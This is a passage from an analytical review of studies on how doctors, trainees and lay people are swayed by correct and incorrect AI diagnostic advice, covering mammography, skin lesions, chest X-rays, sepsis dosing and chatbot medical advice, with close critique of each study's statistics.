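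The experiment had no novices, so it can't show whether 14 years of practice helped with the misses. But it suggests that a senior reader is a better safeguard against false alarms than against missed cancers. This is worrying for screening, because a false alarm usually leads to more tests, while a miss can leave a cancer untreated.

### Weak systems and sceptical experts

If experience makes people more willing to reject advice, it may also make them reject good advice. The ideal test would use a system people have good reason to doubt.

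In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to spot abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. It did well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in the experiment. Since 12 of the 21 were normal, answering "normal" every time would have scored just as well. In 2021 they recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, mostly from the UK. (Radiographers take X-rays and, in some jobs, also interpret them.) Each participant judged three examinations first without AI help, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then with its verdict and stated confidence.

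The feedback improved accuracy overall, but not when the AI was wrong. It also did not help students read X-rays that showed an abnormality, where a mistake is most likely to leave an injury untreated. By the end, both students and qualified staff trusted the system less. However, each participant had only three examinations, which gave them little chance to find out how weak the system was. If the allocation was random, about one participant in six never saw it make a mistake.

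*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a preprint by Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports the most striking contrast between trainees and qualified staff, but it has the least data. Twenty-one clinicians read notes on four real children and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, they had help from ADIS, software that uses the language model BioBERT to underline relevant behaviour in the notes and suggest a diagnosis. When ADIS was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 67% of the time and trainees 0%. When ADIS was right, the qualified clinicians were right 56% of the time and trainees 69%.

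The 0% is none right out of four decisions, and the 67% is four right out of six. If training made no difference, there would still be about a 7% chance that all four right answers came from the trained clinicians. The formal test across all 42 decisions made with ADIS was statistically significant, but ADIS made wrong suggestions for only two of the children. For one of them, the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the notes stating that the child had autism. Even so, only two of the six clinicians who saw ADIS's wrong suggestion for that child gave the right answer, compared with three of the six who worked without ADIS.

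Leroy and colleagues interpret the trained clinicians' lower score with correct advice as scepticism that could become excessive. This is plausible, since the hypothetical expert in the model also lost accuracy by rejecting good advice. But the trained clinicians' score fell from 68% without ADIS to 56% with correct advice, a difference of about two decisions out of 16.

Scepticism about AI may not do much to protect users from bad advice. In *Do as AI say* (2021) by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, physicians read chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it had the AI label, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not. Yet inaccurate advice made diagnoses worse whichever label it had. The radiologists'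 low opinion of AI was a prejudice about the source, and it did not help them tell which advice was wrong.

The experiment also suggests that some of what researchers call automation bias is a more general tendency to follow advice. A junior doctor who defers to a confident consultant may make the same mistake as one who defers to software. Comparing AI advice with no advice can't distinguish this general tendency from a bias specific to automation, and few of the experiments with professionals include advice from a person.

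### Explanations for right and wrong advice

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), a later study by Gaube's group, tested whether showing the reason for a diagnosis helps. Some of the advice came with marks on the X-ray showing where the problem was. Physicians in internal and emergency medicine became significantly more accurate with marked advice presented as coming from an AI. Radiologists improved only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*.

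That experiment gave only correct advice, so it could measure how readily people adopt right advice (*c* in the model) but not how readily they adopt wrong advice (*w*). A mark on an X-ray might help a non-specialist see a real abnormality and also make a false one more convincing.

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested the effect of explaining wrong advice in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (*European Radiology*, 2026). AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports the main results. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI recommendations, and then with recommendations and heatmaps. At least a month passed between rounds. The researchers moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category, which made them wrong but plausible.

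When the AI gave recommendations without heatmaps, and the radiologists saw them before making their own decisions, the junior radiologists followed the altered advice 41.7% of the time and the most experienced 30.0%. With heatmaps, the juniors' rate fell to 20.0%, the largest reduction of any group, while the most experienced still followed the altered advice in about one case in six. Asking the radiologists for their own reading before showing them the AI's advice made little difference. Across all six radiologists, altered advice swayed 36.1% of decisions when it came first and 33.9% when it came after their own reading.

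The case for giving junior staff heatmaps is weaker than the fall from 41.7% to 20.0% suggests. Those figures come from two people, who followed wrong advice 25 times out of 60 in the round without heatmaps and 12 times out of 60 in the next round, with them. Before heatmaps, the two juniors and the two most experienced radiologists differed by seven readings. Statistical adjustment also reduced the apparent benefit. For the whole group, the raw rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8%, but the adjusted odds of following wrong advice fell by 44%, which would reduce a rate of 36.1% to about 24%.

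The order of the rounds is a bigger problem. Everyone saw the heatmaps last, after two rounds with the same mammograms and one with the AI's recommendations. They may have remembered some images or learned that the AI was often slightly wrong. A fairer design would give half the radiologists the heatmaps earlier. The altered advice could also have made heatmaps look more useful than they are. If the researchers changed the category but kept the original heatmap, the two might not have matched, which would have given the radiologists a clue that the advice was wrong. When an AI system makes its own mistake, its heatmap may instead match the advice by highlighting the shadow that caused the error.

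### What planted errors can and can't show

These experiments provide good evidence that wrong advice can change a professional's mind, but much weaker evidence of how often it does so in a hospital.

Most of these experiments include far more AI errors than a hospital would tolerate. Dratsch's simulated system and Pesapane's altered one were wrong about 30% of the time, and half of Kim's scans had a false alarm. Researchers do this because a radiologist would have to read about 1,200 cases to encounter 12 errors from a system that is wrong once in 100 cases. But people who see frequent errors may become suspicious, as Rainey's participants apparently did, and start checking more carefully. If so, the experiments underestimate how readily people follow a system that is nearly always right. They would still overestimate the total harm, because errors are rarer in practice.

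Disease is also much more common in test sets than in clinical practice. Half of the mammograms in Pesapane's experiment showed cancer. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening that Sánchez reviews, readers found cancer in about five women per 1,000 with standard reading and about six with AI support. A radiologist who expects cancer in half of the images may look harder and accept more warnings than one who expects it in one in 200. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examines how high prevalence affects readers. Some experiments are even less like clinical practice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology trainees reports on 15 breast cases that ChatGPT-4 Turbo had made up.

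Participants in a simulation can't harm a patient or get sued, which might make them careless. Dratsch told RSNA, the North American radiology society, that making users feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias. But accountability could also make people more likely to follow the AI. Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up anything the program marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the legal risk. The same doctor might therefore overrule a false alarm in an experiment but order a follow-up scan at work. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, and it probably depends on whether the AI has raised a false alarm or missed something.

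These experiments also leave out some of the ways professionals catch errors at work. Hedman's participants judged still photographs, so they couldn't test how the eardrum moved, which doctors normally rely on to detect fluid. A radiologist in a hospital may be able to compare a scan with an earlier one or ask a colleague, but she may also have patients waiting and be interrupted often.

Showing each participant more images doesn't make up for having small groups. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms each, but only two of them were juniors. If those two happened to be trusting people, having them read another 1,000 mammograms wouldn't show whether other juniors are too. Only Hedman's experiment had larger groups, with 34 to 78 people in each, but it included just three photographs with wrong advice.

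Researchers cannot randomly assign people to have 20 years' experience. Senior doctors differ from junior ones in age, confidence and attitude to software, and some who were bad at the job will have left it. Years of practice were also a poor guide to skill in Hedman's experiment, where medical students and doctors with six to ten years' experience were both 64% accurate without AI. Even a large and reliable gap between junior and senior staff would not show that ten more years of practice would make the juniors safer.

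Sánchez classes findings from simulated reading experiments as signals, evidence that suggests a hypothesis without establishing it. That seems about right for the size of the effect of experience, but somewhat too cautious about its direction. Experienced professionals followed wrong advice less often than beginners on mammograms, brain scans and autism referrals, and probably on eardrums. Leroy and colleagues cite a similar result from wound care, where certified training and experience as a physician reduced agreement with incorrect AI recommendations but did not eliminate it. Neuroradiologists given false alarms and trained clinicians assessing children for autism, the most experienced groups in their experiments, did about as well with wrong advice as with none. But nobody tested the neuroradiologists on aneurysms the AI had missed, and the clinicians made only six decisions with wrong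 advice.

On this evidence, experience usually weakens the effect of wrong advice but doesn't reliably remove it. An analysis of 140 radiologists, however, found no reliable effect of experience, and experiments in dermatology with primary care physicians and medical students raise the separate question of how general medical training compares with expertise in the task. A senior title is weak evidence that someone can work with an AI system unsupervised. A hospital would learn more by testing its own staff on cases that the system is known to get wrong, including some where it misses the disease entirely.

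## Experiments with lay people and other non-experts

Even the least experienced participants in most of those experiments had some clinical training. Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom have none, and nobody checks what they decide to do with its answer.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 experiment in which 623 lay people, 320 medical students and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, with and without AI advice. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, described the published version in an article, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, and the main results it gives for lay people match those in the earlier preprint.

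### Four ways to explain a verdict

The lay participants first read a short guide to the warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and practised on two examples. They then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Half showed melanomas. The researchers had trained the image classifier that gave the advice, and they chose the photographs so that it was right on ten of each participant's 12, which was close to its usual accuracy.

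Everyone saw the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence. The first group saw nothing else. The second also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the diagnosis, the third saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis, and the fourth read a few short reasons written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images.

The classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers told GPT-4V to explain the reasons for it to a lay person, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations therefore always supported the classifier's diagnosis, so they differ from the replies of a chatbot that works out its own answer.

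About half of the participants answered alone before seeing the advice. The rest answered with the advice first, then again after the researchers had hidden it. The before-and-after results below must therefore come from the first group, which had roughly 80 people for each kind of explanation.

### Gains from right advice, losses from wrong advice

With AI advice, lay people's accuracy at telling melanomas from harmless moles in photographs rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The classifier alone would have scored 83.3% on the same photographs. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which could easily be chance, so there is little sign that the advice helped people catch more cancers.

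| Explanation | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points | 63% |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points | 62% |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points | 61% |
| Written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points | 61% |

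The last column gives the AI accuracy at which the gains and losses would cancel out, calculated from the two columns that list them. For the written reasons, this is 21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1), or about 61%. The four results are nearly the same because the written reasons increased the gain and the loss in roughly equal proportion. They are also fairly close to the 57% threshold for the invented novice in the simple model.

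The calculation assumes that both effects stay the same size however accurate the AI is. That is unlikely, because people would probably follow a weaker system less, and it would also get easier photographs wrong. The 61% is therefore a rough estimate of the accuracy at which advice starts to do harm. The calculation also gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm.

A developer who looked only at average accuracy would add the written reasons. If the AI were right on 83.3% of 1,000 photographs, people given its reasons would classify about 40 more of those photographs correctly than people given only its verdict, and about 11 more of the remaining photographs incorrectly. The reasons would leave people worse off if each of those 11 errors did about four times as much harm as each of the 40 corrections did good, which could happen if many of the 11 were melanomas that people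 dismissed as moles.

The evidence that written reasons mislead people more than a bare verdict is weaker than it looks in the table. Adding reasons increased the gain from right advice by 4.8 points and the loss from wrong advice by 6.5 points, but each difference could be due to chance. Only a test that combined the two, by comparing the gap between right and wrong advice, was statistically significant, and that result was close to the threshold. The evidence that wrong advice misled lay people is much stronger.

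If lay people on their own were about as accurate on the photographs the AI got wrong as on the rest, the fall of 21.1 points means that wrong advice made them give up only about 30% of their right answers (*w* in the model). On the same assumption, right advice corrected about 44% of their wrong answers (*c*). The Swedish medical students who judged eardrums gave up about 58% of their right answers, but their photographs were unusually hard, and the assumption behind the estimates for lay people may well be false.

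### How a wrong explanation can sound right

The classifier mistook one photograph of an unusual-looking but harmless mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V's reasons for the verdict included "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and the participants had just read about it. Participants who checked the statement against the photograph would probably have found some asymmetry, because harmless moles of this type are often uneven. To reject the verdict, participants needed to know how uneven a harmless mole can look.

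This was typical. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V seldom invented signs, but often cited ones that were unclear or only partly present. Advice to check whether an AI has made something up would not help much with these errors.

Lay people were also poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI's verdict was right but the explanation was poor, written reasons improved accuracy by about 11 points more than heatmaps and about 9 points more than similar photographs. Written reasons also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy when the verdict was wrong. Zewe's MIT News article on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that people were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model helped them.

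Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasons persuade because they are easy to follow. People have to interpret a heatmap or compare similar photographs, while a few sentences seem to give a complete account. This fits Sánchez's suspicion that fluent language conveys more confidence than an answer deserves. But the experiment didn't vary fluency or tone separately from content, so people may have responded to the extra information rather than to how it was written. The researchers also acknowledge that GPT-4V may have sounded more confident because they told it to list only signs it was certain of. A chatbot that mentioned its doubts might have misled fewer people.

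### Whether the physicians resisted errors

The physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of many skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a temporary rash called pityriasis rosea, or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like a rash. The advice came from different classifiers, which were right on about 79% of the chosen photographs.

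When the advice was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues concluded that the physicians had relied on their own training. Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a firewall.

However, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could have lowered their accuracy by at most 11.5 points, compared with about 70 for the lay people. Around 76 physicians answered before seeing the advice, and each saw about two and a half wrong suggestions. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have started with about 22 right answers in total on those photographs, or five or six for each kind of explanation. They probably had fewer, since photographs that a classifier gets wrong are often hard for people too. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a strong tendency among the physicians to follow wrong advice.

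Accuracy also misses the most likely way for wrong advice to mislead these physicians, which is to move them from one wrong diagnosis to another. Suppose a physician types "eczema" for a Lyme disease rash, then changes it to "psoriasis" because the AI says so. She has followed wrong advice, but her accuracy hasn't changed. A better measure would be how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis. It should be possible to count this from the data, because they typed their answers.

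The physicians' response to right advice suggests that they were cautious about the AI's advice in general. With AI, their first diagnosis was right in about a third of cases, an increase of 21.5 percentage points, and one of their three diagnoses was right in about 60%, an increase of 43.5 points. If right advice produced all of the increase in right first diagnoses, it changed a wrong first diagnosis to the right one only about 30% of the time. Physicians often seem to have listed the AI's suggestion second or third instead. This would limit the harm from wrong advice, but it also wastes much of the right advice, and it doesn't show that they could tell right advice from wrong.

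Participants would also have seen more wrong advice in a clinic, because the researchers chose photographs that made the AI look better than it was. In wider testing, the main classifier's accuracy averaged only about 48% across the four conditions.

Written reasons raised the accuracy of physicians' first diagnoses by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the AI's verdict alone, though the difference between the two could be chance. But physicians who read the reasons had a much better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. A physician who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist, so better calibration could prevent harm even when it doesn't improve the diagnosis.

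### Deference or lack of skill

Xu and colleagues also tried to identify who follows AI advice uncritically. Participants counted as deferential if they answered incorrectly in every case where the AI was wrong, and as non-deferential if they got at least one of those cases right.

Because this label is based only on final answers, it also applies to people who would have been wrong anyway. Each lay participant saw two photographs with wrong advice. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 80% of the time would have a 4% chance of getting both wrong, while someone who ignored it and was right 60% of the time would have a 16% chance. The less skilled person is four times as likely to count as deferential, although neither followed any advice.

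The problem is much worse for the physicians. If they had all ignored the AI and been right 11.5% of the time, about 74% would still have counted as deferential.

The "deferential" label therefore gives weak support to one of the study's most quoted conclusions, that AI most easily misleads the people who most need help. Deferential lay participants were right 65.8% of the time before they saw any advice, compared with 72.5% for the others. Some of that difference would have appeared even if nobody had followed the AI. The conclusion may still be true, because people who know less are less able to check advice.

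Following the AI was also a sensible strategy for weaker participants. Someone who is right 66% of the time gains 17 percentage points by always deferring to an AI that is right 83% of the time. The deferential group gained more from the advice than the others, about 9 points compared with 4, and most of the gap between the groups disappeared. Warning these people to trust their own judgment might have improved their accuracy on the two photographs with wrong advice but reduced it by more on the other ten.

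Personal experience of illness didn't seem to protect people either. After adjustment for age and other traits, lay participants who had had a skin disease were about 13 points more likely to count as deferential than those who hadn't. Having a rash treated may teach someone little about recognising a melanoma, and perhaps makes them more inclined to take medical advice. People who thought well of AI systems were also more often deferential, and they were slightly more accurate overall, as one would expect when the AI was usually right.

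### Medical students on the physicians' task

Lay people and physicians did different tasks with different AI systems, and Xu and colleagues say the two results are not directly comparable. To address this, they recruited medical students, who diagnosed the same conditions as the physicians with the same AI.

After adjustment for other differences, physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential, with a plausible range from less than 1 point to 13. Participants who said they knew more about skin disease were also 7.3 points less likely to be deferential. These differences are modest, although the study's publicity describes physicians as resilient.

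The comparison removes the difference in task but keeps the flawed label. Suppose the students were right 8% of the time without AI (an invented figure) and nobody in either group followed any advice. About 81% of the students would still count as deferential, compared with 74% of the physicians. This 7-point gap is as large as the one Xu and colleagues found, and it would come entirely from what the two groups knew about skin. Nobody can say how much of the real gap reflects how the groups used the advice, but some of it probably does, since the researchers also report that students relied on the AI more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

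Columbia DBMI also states that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", though the detailed results are less consistent. Participants with 10 to 20 years of medical experience deferred less often than those with one to three years, but those with five to ten years, and those with more than 20, did not reliably differ from the least experienced. Higher scores on a short reasoning test were also associated with less deference, even after adjustment for experience.

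A fairer test would give physicians a task they can do well without help, such as telling melanomas from moles, and count how many right answers they abandoned. The neuroradiologists who dismissed false alarms about aneurysms passed a test of this kind, but there were only three of them. The evidence supports some advantage for primary care physicians over students in judging skin disease, but it provides very little information about the size of their advantage over lay people.

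### Advice before or after the user's own answer

Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before giving any answer, and the rest gave an initial answer first. The order made almost no difference to final accuracy. The two groups differed by half a point among lay people and by 2 points among physicians, and either difference could be due to chance.

Hiding the advice and asking people to reconsider did not undo its influence. Among lay people who saw the advice first, accuracy changed by only 0.2 points after it was hidden. Most of them seem to have kept their first answer.

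More participants counted as deferential when the advice came first, which Columbia DBMI calls the weak point in the physicians' firewall. The increase averaged 8.4 percentage points among lay people and was 19 points among physicians who read written reasons. Each physician group had only about 19 people, so the 19-point increase amounts to three or four physicians. Neither increase was significant after statistical adjustment, and physicians who saw only the verdict showed no increase.

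Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, although their data support this only slightly. The effect of order was also small among the breast radiologists. Committing first did not reduce final accuracy, so the main objection is the extra time it takes.

### Light and dark skin

People often recognise skin disease less well on dark skin, partly because textbooks and training images show dark skin less often. To avoid making this worse, Xu and colleagues trained their AI classifiers to perform about equally well on light and dark skin. Half of the photographs they showed participants were of dark skin.

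Lay people were 3.3 points more accurate on light skin than on dark skin before the advice, and 1.7 points more accurate with it. Among physicians, the gap went from 4.6 points to 2.9. The gap narrowed in both groups, but direct tests found no significant change in either.

The accuracy of the AI may matter as much as its fairness. In an earlier experiment with primary care physicians, cited by Xu and colleagues, a system that was right 84% of the time reduced the difference in diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin, while one that was right 47% of the time increased it. Physicians who find a condition harder to recognise on dark skin are less able to tell when the advice is wrong, so an inaccurate system can do the most harm to the patients whom doctors already diagnose least well.

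### From a diagnosis to a decision

A patient at home needs to decide whether to see a doctor and how soon, but seldom needs to distinguish a melanoma from a nevus. An AI system can help people tell the two apart without helping them decide whether or when to seek care.

Lutton (2026) describes a randomised trial in *JAMA Dermatology* in which people tried to identify skin problems from photographs. Those who used an AI prototype were right 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those who searched the web. They were also more confident in their diagnoses, but had no better understanding of what to do next. Someone in that position could end up less safe, particularly if the diagnosis is wrong and sounds harmless.

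A University of Oxford trial found that even the improvement in naming conditions can disappear when people have to question a chatbot themselves. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios. Participants had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models released in 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever source they would normally use.

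When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% on average. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

Much of the loss happened in the conversation between the user and the model, and wrong advice explains only part of it. A model that names a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario clearly has most of the medical knowledge the task requires.

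### What users leave out

Some participants in the Oxford trial left important symptoms out of their messages, although their scenario listed everything they needed. The man with double vision similarly left out his fear of a stroke. A doctor taking a history asks about what a patient hasn't mentioned, whereas these models often answered without asking for more information. Knowing which details matter is a form of domain expertise, so people with little medical knowledge are likely to give an AI system worse information, as well as being less able to judge its reply.

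Small differences in wording could also change the advice in ways participants could not have foreseen. Two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, an emergency. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

Other failures came after the model had replied. The models often mentioned a relevant condition, but participants left it out of their final answers. The replies tended to offer several possibilities, and someone without medical training has little basis for choosing between them. A doctor can use such a list as a reminder of what to rule out, while a patient may pick the condition that sounds most familiar or least frightening.

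In a conversation, the AI's accuracy, *a*, depends on the user as well as the software, although the simple model of advice treats it as a property of the software alone. Suppose a chatbot is right 85% of the time when people describe their symptoms fully and 60% of the time when they leave things out. If the gains and losses from the mole experiment applied, people who gave a full description would become about 8 percentage points more accurate than they were without the chatbot, while people who gave a partial one would become slightly less accurate. A test that used only complete descriptions would give an accuracy of 85% for both groups.

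Bean and colleagues found that neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real participants would fail. A patient simulated by a language model may describe its symptoms more completely than a worried person would. Newer chatbots that ask follow-up questions might draw out some of the symptoms users leave out, but they would be less help to a user who receives a good answer along with four others and can't tell which one to act on.

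## Large datasets and reviews on whether experience predicts harm

In Dratsch's mammogram experiment (27 participants) and Kim's aneurysm experiment (nine), experienced radiologists followed wrong advice less often than inexperienced ones. Studies with many more professionals have mostly found that experience poorly predicts whom AI helps and whom it harms. The findings seem to conflict partly because the larger studies usually measured something other than how often people followed wrong advice.

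### A separate estimate for each radiologist

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The AI was CheXpert, a research model that gives a probability for each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a broken rib. 107 radiologists each judged 30 patients with the AI and 30 others without it. The other 33, from a Vietnamese hospital chain, judged the same 60 patients with and without it, in sessions at least two weeks apart.

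The radiologists gave a probability for each finding, from 0 to 100. Yu and colleagues compared each answer with the average answer of five senior chest radiologists, so someone who answered 70 when the panel averaged 90 had an error of 20. They measured the AI's benefit to a radiologist as the radiologist's average error without it minus the average error with it.

The AI's effect varied among radiologists. Across all the findings, the radiologist it helped most improved by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the one it harmed most got worse by 1.3. These changes are small for that scale, but the radiologists' average errors without AI were only about 6 to 14 points. For judgments of whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from an improvement of 5.6 points to a loss of 8.9.

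None of three traits, alone or together, reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit more from AI: more than six years of experience, a specialism in chest radiology, and previous use of AI tools. When Yu and colleagues used all three to make the prediction, the radiologists expected to gain more gained 0.07 points and the rest gained 0.09.

For comparison, they also sorted the radiologists by how much each had gained, which gave a gap of 0.83 points between the top and bottom halves. Sorting people by their results will always produce a gap, so 0.83 is best read as the most any predictor could achieve. The margins of error around 0.07 and 0.09 are wide enough to include a real difference of about half of 0.83. The study is therefore good evidence that these traits don't strongly predict who benefits, but it can't rule out that they predict it moderately.

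### Why weak readers can seem to gain most

Yu and colleagues tested whether AI helps the weakest radiologists most, as many people expect. They measured skill by each radiologist's unaided error, which is more direct than using years in practice. A simple analysis seemed to confirm the expectation, because radiologists gained about 0.31 points more from the AI for each extra point of unaided error.

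Regression to the mean can produce this pattern even when the AI does nothing. Unusually good or bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, because they are partly due to luck that doesn't repeat. Suppose 100 radiologists are equally skilled, each with a true average error of 10 points, and the AI has no effect on any of them. On their unaided cases, some are unlucky and have an error of 12, while others are lucky and have an error of 8. On their next set of cases, with the AI, both groups have an error of about 10. The "weak" readers appear to have improved by two points and the "strong" ones to have worsened by two.

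The trouble is that the same measurement appears twice. Unaided error serves as the measure of skill and also as the starting point for the gain, so bad luck makes a radiologist look both weaker and more improved. If the AI in fact helps everyone equally, the slope that the simple analysis finds is

L / (S + L)

where S is the variance in unaided error that comes from real differences in skill and L is the variance that comes from luck. Luck would need to account for only 31% of the total to produce a slope of 0.31.

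Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring skill and benefit on different patients (split sampling). From the patients each radiologist had read without AI, they used one at a time as the baseline for the gain and estimated the radiologist's skill from the rest. The relationship between skill and benefit was then no longer statistically significant. Gains also did not rise steadily as skill fell. Radiologists of middling skill gained most, while the weakest seemed to do slightly worse with AI, though that could be chance.

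Weaker readers gained significantly more on three of the 15 individual findings, but none of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Chance alone would typically produce about one such difference rather than three, so weaker readers may still gain more on some tasks.

Skill did predict how accurate radiologists were with the AI. When Yu and colleagues divided them into five groups by unaided error, the average error with AI was about 8 points in the best group and about 15 in the worst. The final reading affects the patient, so a hospital still has good reason to prefer the stronger reader, even if the AI changes both readers' accuracy by the same amount.

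### Accurate advice without an average gain

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, report on the same experiment with more participants, so their results are not independent confirmation. The August 2026 version includes 227 radiologists. CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of them, so most would have done better by copying it. But on average they were no more accurate with its predictions than without them. Giving them the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert did not receive, improved their accuracy.

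The radiologists moved their answers towards the AI's predictions, but gave those predictions too little weight when combining them with their own evidence. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

If they had only underweighted the AI's predictions, they would still have done better with the AI than without it. The harm comes from this correlation neglect, which can occur even in someone who distrusts the AI. Suppose a radiologist thinks the odds of pneumonia are 4 to 1. On its own, the AI's prediction would justify multiplying those odds by four, but most of it repeats what she has already seen, so she should multiply them by only 1.2. Being sceptical, she doubles them instead of quadrupling them, but she is still overconfident, putting the probability at 89% when it should be about 83%.

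Agarwal and colleagues also found that the AI helped radiologists when they were unsure and harmed them when they were confident. The same radiologist can be unsure about one X-ray and confident about the next, which may be one reason fixed traits such as years in practice predict the benefit so poorly.

They conclude that most patients would be better served by either the radiologist or the AI alone than by a radiologist with AI help, unless training can correct these mistakes. That conclusion depends on treating the panel's opinion as correct. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so there was probably no better standard, but the AI's predictions and the panel's answers could contain the same errors.

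### What the reviews counted

*Automation bias*, a 2012 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, predates current AI systems. It examined how often the bias occurs and what makes it stronger or weaker. The most recent count of studies in medicine is in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). This scoping review, a survey of what researchers have studied and found, covers 45 studies published between June 2013 and May 2025.

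Researchers examined expertise more often than any other factor, in 34 of the 45 studies. Nine studies found that AI had a similar effect on the performance of experts and non-experts, two found that experts gained more, and six found that non-experts gained more. (These add up to 17, although the review's discussion gives each figure out of 16.) The nine include two studies in which neither group gained anything on average: Yu and colleagues' study and an experiment in which a chatbot failed to improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning.

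A count like this can make experience look less important than it is. A small study will often find no statistically significant difference between experts and non-experts even when there is one, and is then counted as finding similar effects. The studies also defined "expert" differently. Some compared specialists with other qualified doctors, and others compared qualified doctors with trainees.

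Thirteen of the 45 studies analysed right and wrong advice separately, but Jackson and colleagues cite only two that compared how experts and non-experts responded to wrong advice. Experts were less likely to follow it in both studies, one of which was Gaube's X-ray experiment. The review required at least 30 participants, which excludes experiments the size of Dratsch's and Kim's. This minimum is reasonable for studying differences between people, but it removes much of the evidence that experience protects against wrong advice.

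The review found somewhat more evidence on how experts treat advice in general. In four of five studies, experts trusted the AI less than non-experts did or found it less helpful. In five of ten studies, experts agreed with the AI less often, and the other five found no clear pattern. Jackson and colleagues suggest that expertise mainly affects how readily people accept advice, and that whether this helps depends on how accurate those people are compared with the AI.

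### Doses for patients with sepsis

Most of the studies in the review concern diagnosis. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set a rate of intravenous fluid and a dose of a drug that raises blood pressure for each patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some cases the doctors saw doses suggested by AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients.

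The AI's suggestions clearly changed what the doctors prescribed, but years of experience were unrelated to how close they came to the AI's fluid dose. For the blood-pressure drug, more experienced doctors came slightly closer to the AI's dose. That result only just reached statistical significance, and the study didn't adjust for running several tests. Experience accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

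This counts against the idea that senior doctors generally resist AI, but we can learn little from it about safety. Experts disagree about the right doses in sepsis, so nobody could tell whether a doctor who followed the AI had made a mistake. A doctor whose dose was close to the AI's might also have chosen it without the AI. Only 13 of the 86 participants were junior doctors.

### Four more medical tasks

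*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed four experiments in which clinicians gave an answer, saw AI advice and then answered again. The paper reports 330 clinicians, although the samples it describes add up to 314. The largest experiment had 274 specialists and trainees, who looked for bleeding and inflammation in short videos of the gut. The AI was simulated and right 80% of the time.

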